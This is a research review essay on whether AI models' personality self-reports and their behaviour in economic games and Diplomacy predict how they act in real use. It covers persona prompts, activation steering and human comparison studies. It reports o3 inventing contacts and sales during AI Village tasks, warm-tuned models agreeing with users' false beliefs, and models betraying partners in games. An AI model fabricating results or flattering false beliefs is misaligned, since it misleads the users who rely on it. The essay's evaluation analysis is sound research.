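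About 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and behaviour on a task were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 5% expected if the two were unrelated. But only 52% of the significant links went in the direction that studies of people would suggest, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. Either the self-reports are related to behaviour in ways that the human traits don't capture, or repeated runs of a few models made chance patterns look significant.

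The results for individual models compare repeated runs of the same model under different prompts and temperatures. They can show whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives way more often under conditions in which it also calls itself more agreeable, but not whether models that call themselves agreeable give way more than other models do, which someone choosing between models would want to know. Larger models looked more consistent, with 64% of links in the human direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, but only Qwen3-235B's result was clearly better than chance.

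Han and colleagues also told models to be agreeable. The models' self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but their sycophancy hardly changed overall. This suggests that persona prompts can change how models describe themselves without changing how they behave, although an agreeable person doesn't have to give way on a moral question. The study's honesty task is even further from a contest, since it checks whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model could do very well on that task and still break its promises in Diplomacy.

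*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* compares a questionnaire with an actual game. Social value orientation is the weight a person gives to other people's gains relative to their own. The test has six questions, each offering nine ways to share points with a stranger, and turns the answers into an angle:

angle = arctan((average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50))

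A person who leaves the stranger an average of 50 scores 0°, and one who gives away as much as they keep scores 45°. People with larger angles tend to pass more often in the centipede game instead of taking the pot.

The researchers found no such link between questionnaire answers and play in eight models. With so few models, they could easily have missed one, and three of the eight answered less than 23% of the comprehension questions correctly. The models' questionnaire answers were also unstable. Reversing the order of the options changed some models' angles, and GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when the prompt asked it to predict a participant's choices instead of making its own. When the researchers assigned the models an angle and told them to act accordingly, most of them did, and higher angles generally made them less likely to grab the pot. This suggests the models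 could work out how a generous player would behave.

### Words and choices in the ultimatum game

In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) found that an assigned personality can change a model's statements without changing its actions. They had 17 open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters play the ultimatum game. A proposer has €40 and either splits it evenly or keeps €32 and offers €8. The responder can accept the offer, or reject it and leave both with nothing. Every responder faced the €8 offer.

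The prompt gave each player one of five levels of selfishness. At the lowest, the player rarely harms others and puts fairness ahead of personal gain. At the highest, it will "ruthlessly pursue" its own interests. A sixth group had no assigned personality. Each model made 1,000 decisions per group in each role at each of two temperatures, so the experiment produced about

17 × 6 × 1,000 × 2 × 2 = 408,000 decisions

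The share of proposers who chose the even split fell from 91% at the lowest level of selfishness to 17% at the highest. Responders accepted about 80% of the offers whatever their personality, but the way they wrote about fairness in their justifications changed systematically with it. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the models complied with the personality in words without a corresponding change in motive.

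A simpler explanation for the responders is that selfish and kind ones both have good reason to accept. The selfish one gets €8 instead of nothing, and the kind one avoids costing the proposer €32. If so, a model that followed its prompt perfectly would accept at every level and give different reasons. Proposers with different personalities should offer different splits, and in that role the models' choices did change a great deal.

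A better test would give responders a choice that selfish and kind personalities would make differently. For example, responders could choose between €8 for themselves and €32 for the proposer, or €10 for themselves and nothing for the proposer. A selfish responder would take the €10, while a kind one would accept €8. If models with opposite personalities still chose alike, the case that their words don't match their motives would be much stronger.

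The average of 80% may also hide differences between models, since some could have become more willing to accept offers as they became more selfish, and others less willing. Ferraz and colleagues report large differences across the 17 models. Their comparison with people is harder to use, because they write in one place that selfish people accept unfair offers more often and in another that they reject them more often. The odds ratio they quote, 0.40 for each step up in selfishness, implies that selfish people reject more.

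### Steering towards forgiveness

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without touching the prompt. As a language model reads and writes, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers called activations. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, looked for patterns in these numbers that correspond to traits, using the small model Qwen 2.5-7B. For altruism, they had the model answer 50 moral dilemmas, with prompts that encouraged either altruistic or selfish answers. They then subtracted the average activations of the selfish answers from those of the altruistic ones. The result is a direction x, which they added to the activations a in one layer while the model played:

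new a = a + βx

β sets the strength of the push. In the dictator game, where the other player has no say, the model gave away an average of $15 out of $100 with β at 0 and $55 with β at 3. A push in the opposite direction didn't reliably make the model more selfish, and a strong one made it offer more. Selfishness in this model may therefore not be simply the opposite of altruism. Very strong pushes in either direction also made the answers less coherent, and the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

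The push worked less well for forgiveness. In one game, the model decided how much money to entrust to a player who had betrayed it before. As β rose, the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, rated the model's answers as more forgiving, but the model's choices became less forgiving. It wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and sent about $30 as a cautious first step. Without the push, it tended to express sympathy for the other player's difficulties and consider what it might gain itself.

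How Sun and Zhang built the forgiveness direction may explain this. They defined the trait as responses that "emphasize giving second chances", and the same judge that later rated the games chose the examples. They may therefore have isolated the model's way of talking about forgiveness. A direction built from the model's choices, such as how much money it sent after a betrayal, might change behaviour more reliably. The study also covers only one small model.

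Sun and Zhang built separate directions for the model's own altruism and for how altruistic it expects others to be, and the two only partly overlapped. In a contest, a player may defect because it is greedy or because it expects the other player to defect, and the moves alone would look the same either way. Asking each model to predict its opponent's move, as Payne did in his simulated nuclear crises, helps to separate these reasons.

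### Reading private reasoning as motive

Many of the experiments in earlier sections rely on what models write in private. Xie and colleagues score it for self-interest, and Payne quotes it to explain why a leader launched a missile. One reason for caution comes from the ultimatum game, where Ferraz and colleagues had models write their decision before their justification. A language model produces text in order, so the justification could not have affected the decision.

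A reason written before the move can affect it, since the model generates the move with that reasoning in its context. Even then, the move may have another cause. In Sun and Zhang's experiment, changing the model's activations changed both its reasoning and its choice, yet the model explained the choice in terms of kindness or payoffs. Someone who read only the answer would have had no reason to suspect another cause.

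Private reasoning is still useful evidence of what a model noticed, as with Claude Opus 5 and the law on price-fixing. Researchers can test whether a stated reason affects a model's move by editing the reason and letting the model continue. If the model playing France writes in its diary that it will attack because Germany is weak, they could change "weak" to "strong" and see whether it still attacks. If it does, the stated reason is a poor guide to its motive.

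### Why a warm model may still betray

Some personality tests, such as AA-PersonalityBench from the testing company Artificial Analysis (October 2026), measure a model's manner, scoring qualities like warmth and flattery. These qualities matter to anyone who talks to a chatbot all day, but they are weak evidence of whether it will keep an agreement. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma described earlier, Kimi-K2-Thinking stayed friendly almost throughout and then defected in the last round. Warmth can also help a player betray someone, because the player has to win their trust first.

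Making a model warmer can also make its conduct worse. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained five models to sound warmer. The warm versions made 10% to 30% more mistakes on subjects such as medical advice and conspiracy theories, and were about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Versions trained to sound colder were as accurate as the originals. So a high score for warmth may be a reason to check a model's honesty more carefully.

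### What hostile play reveals about people

Human players offer a useful comparison because researchers can measure their personalities outside the game. In *Playing mean*, Drmola and Kleiner (2024) observed 258 university students who played Diplomacy online between 2018 and 2020 as part of a course on military strategy. The students played anonymously, usually for about nine weeks. Nine analysts read the orders and messages from all 38 games and scored each player from 1 to 6 on aggression, betrayal, manipulation and domination.

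After the course, 140 of the players (54%) filled in a questionnaire on social dominance orientation, which measures approval of hierarchies between groups. It asks, for example, whether some groups of people are simply inferior to others. The scores were only weakly related to hostile play:

| | Correlation with social dominance score | Correlation with success in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 0.14 | 0.76 |
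| Betrayal | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Manipulation | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Domination | 0.13 | 0.62 |

None of the correlations with the questionnaire was statistically significant, and Drmola and Kleiner conclude that the players mostly did not "play as themselves", which overstates the result a little. With 140 players, the 95% interval for the correlation with manipulation runs from about −0.01 to 0.32. The data rule out a strong link but are compatible with the correlations of up to 0.3 that Mischel found between people's behaviour in different situations. A study would need about 350 players to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.15.

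Nonresponse could also have weakened the link if the most domineering players were less likely to reply, although the 46% who did not reply looked similar to the rest on the other measures. The questionnaire is also about society, and a player can believe in equality between groups and still enjoy conquering countries in a game. A questionnaire about competitiveness or honesty might have shown a stronger link.

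The analysts counted rapid expansion as a sign of aggression, and the researchers measured success by the number of supply centres a player held at the end. Part of the 0.76 association between aggression and success therefore comes from how the two were measured. Even so, hostile play was clearly linked to winning, so gentle people had good reason to play aggressively. Results from other games vary. Agreeableness predicted cooperative behaviour well in World of Warcraft but was among the hardest traits to detect in Neverwinter Nights.

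Play may reveal more about models than about people, because people learn from childhood to keep games separate from the rest of life and developers may not have trained a model to do the same. But if several weeks of Diplomacy reveal so little about what a student believes, a few matches are a weak basis for claims about what a model values.

### From the game to the job

No published study seems to have tested whether a model's scores in contests predict its conduct in ordinary use. Kumar and colleagues come closest with a study that, according to their title, shows that cooperative profiles from games predict how well teams of models perform in scientific workflows. That is encouraging for anyone assembling a team of agents, but good performance doesn't establish that the models will be honest about their mistakes or keep promises to a customer.

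The remaining evidence is anecdotal. AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* reports that o3, the schemer of the Diplomacy matches, made up a 93-person contact list, a phone, a budget and merchandise sales while working on open-ended tasks. Careless invention explains this better than scheming does, because the list did o3 no good, though someone who believed the Diplomacy reports could take it as proof that o3 is dishonest. Little in o3's Diplomacy play suggested that it would invent things carelessly.

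A proper test would start with one trait and one outcome, such as a model's betrayal rate across several games and the share of commitments it breaks at work. A company that uses agents to deal with suppliers could assign each new negotiation to a model at random, since otherwise some models might get harder cases. People who don't know which model was involved would then check whether it kept its promises and told the truth about any it broke. In some cases, the model would have to stand to gain from breaking a commitment, because nearly every model will keep a promise when it loses nothing by doing so.

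The number of models is a bigger obstacle than the number of negotiations. With 20 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and a study would need about 85 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. Models from the same company may also resemble one another, so they would provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

Comparing models in pairs would be more practical. Before each trial, the researchers would use only the contest results to predict which of two models will break more commitments at work, and they would publish that prediction. If conduct in the contests is unrelated to conduct at work, about half the predictions should be right, and 15 or more out of 20 would be right by luck only about 2% of the time. The researchers should also make predictions from a general ability score and from a questionnaire.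 If either predicted as well as the contests, there would be little reason to run hundreds of games of Diplomacy.
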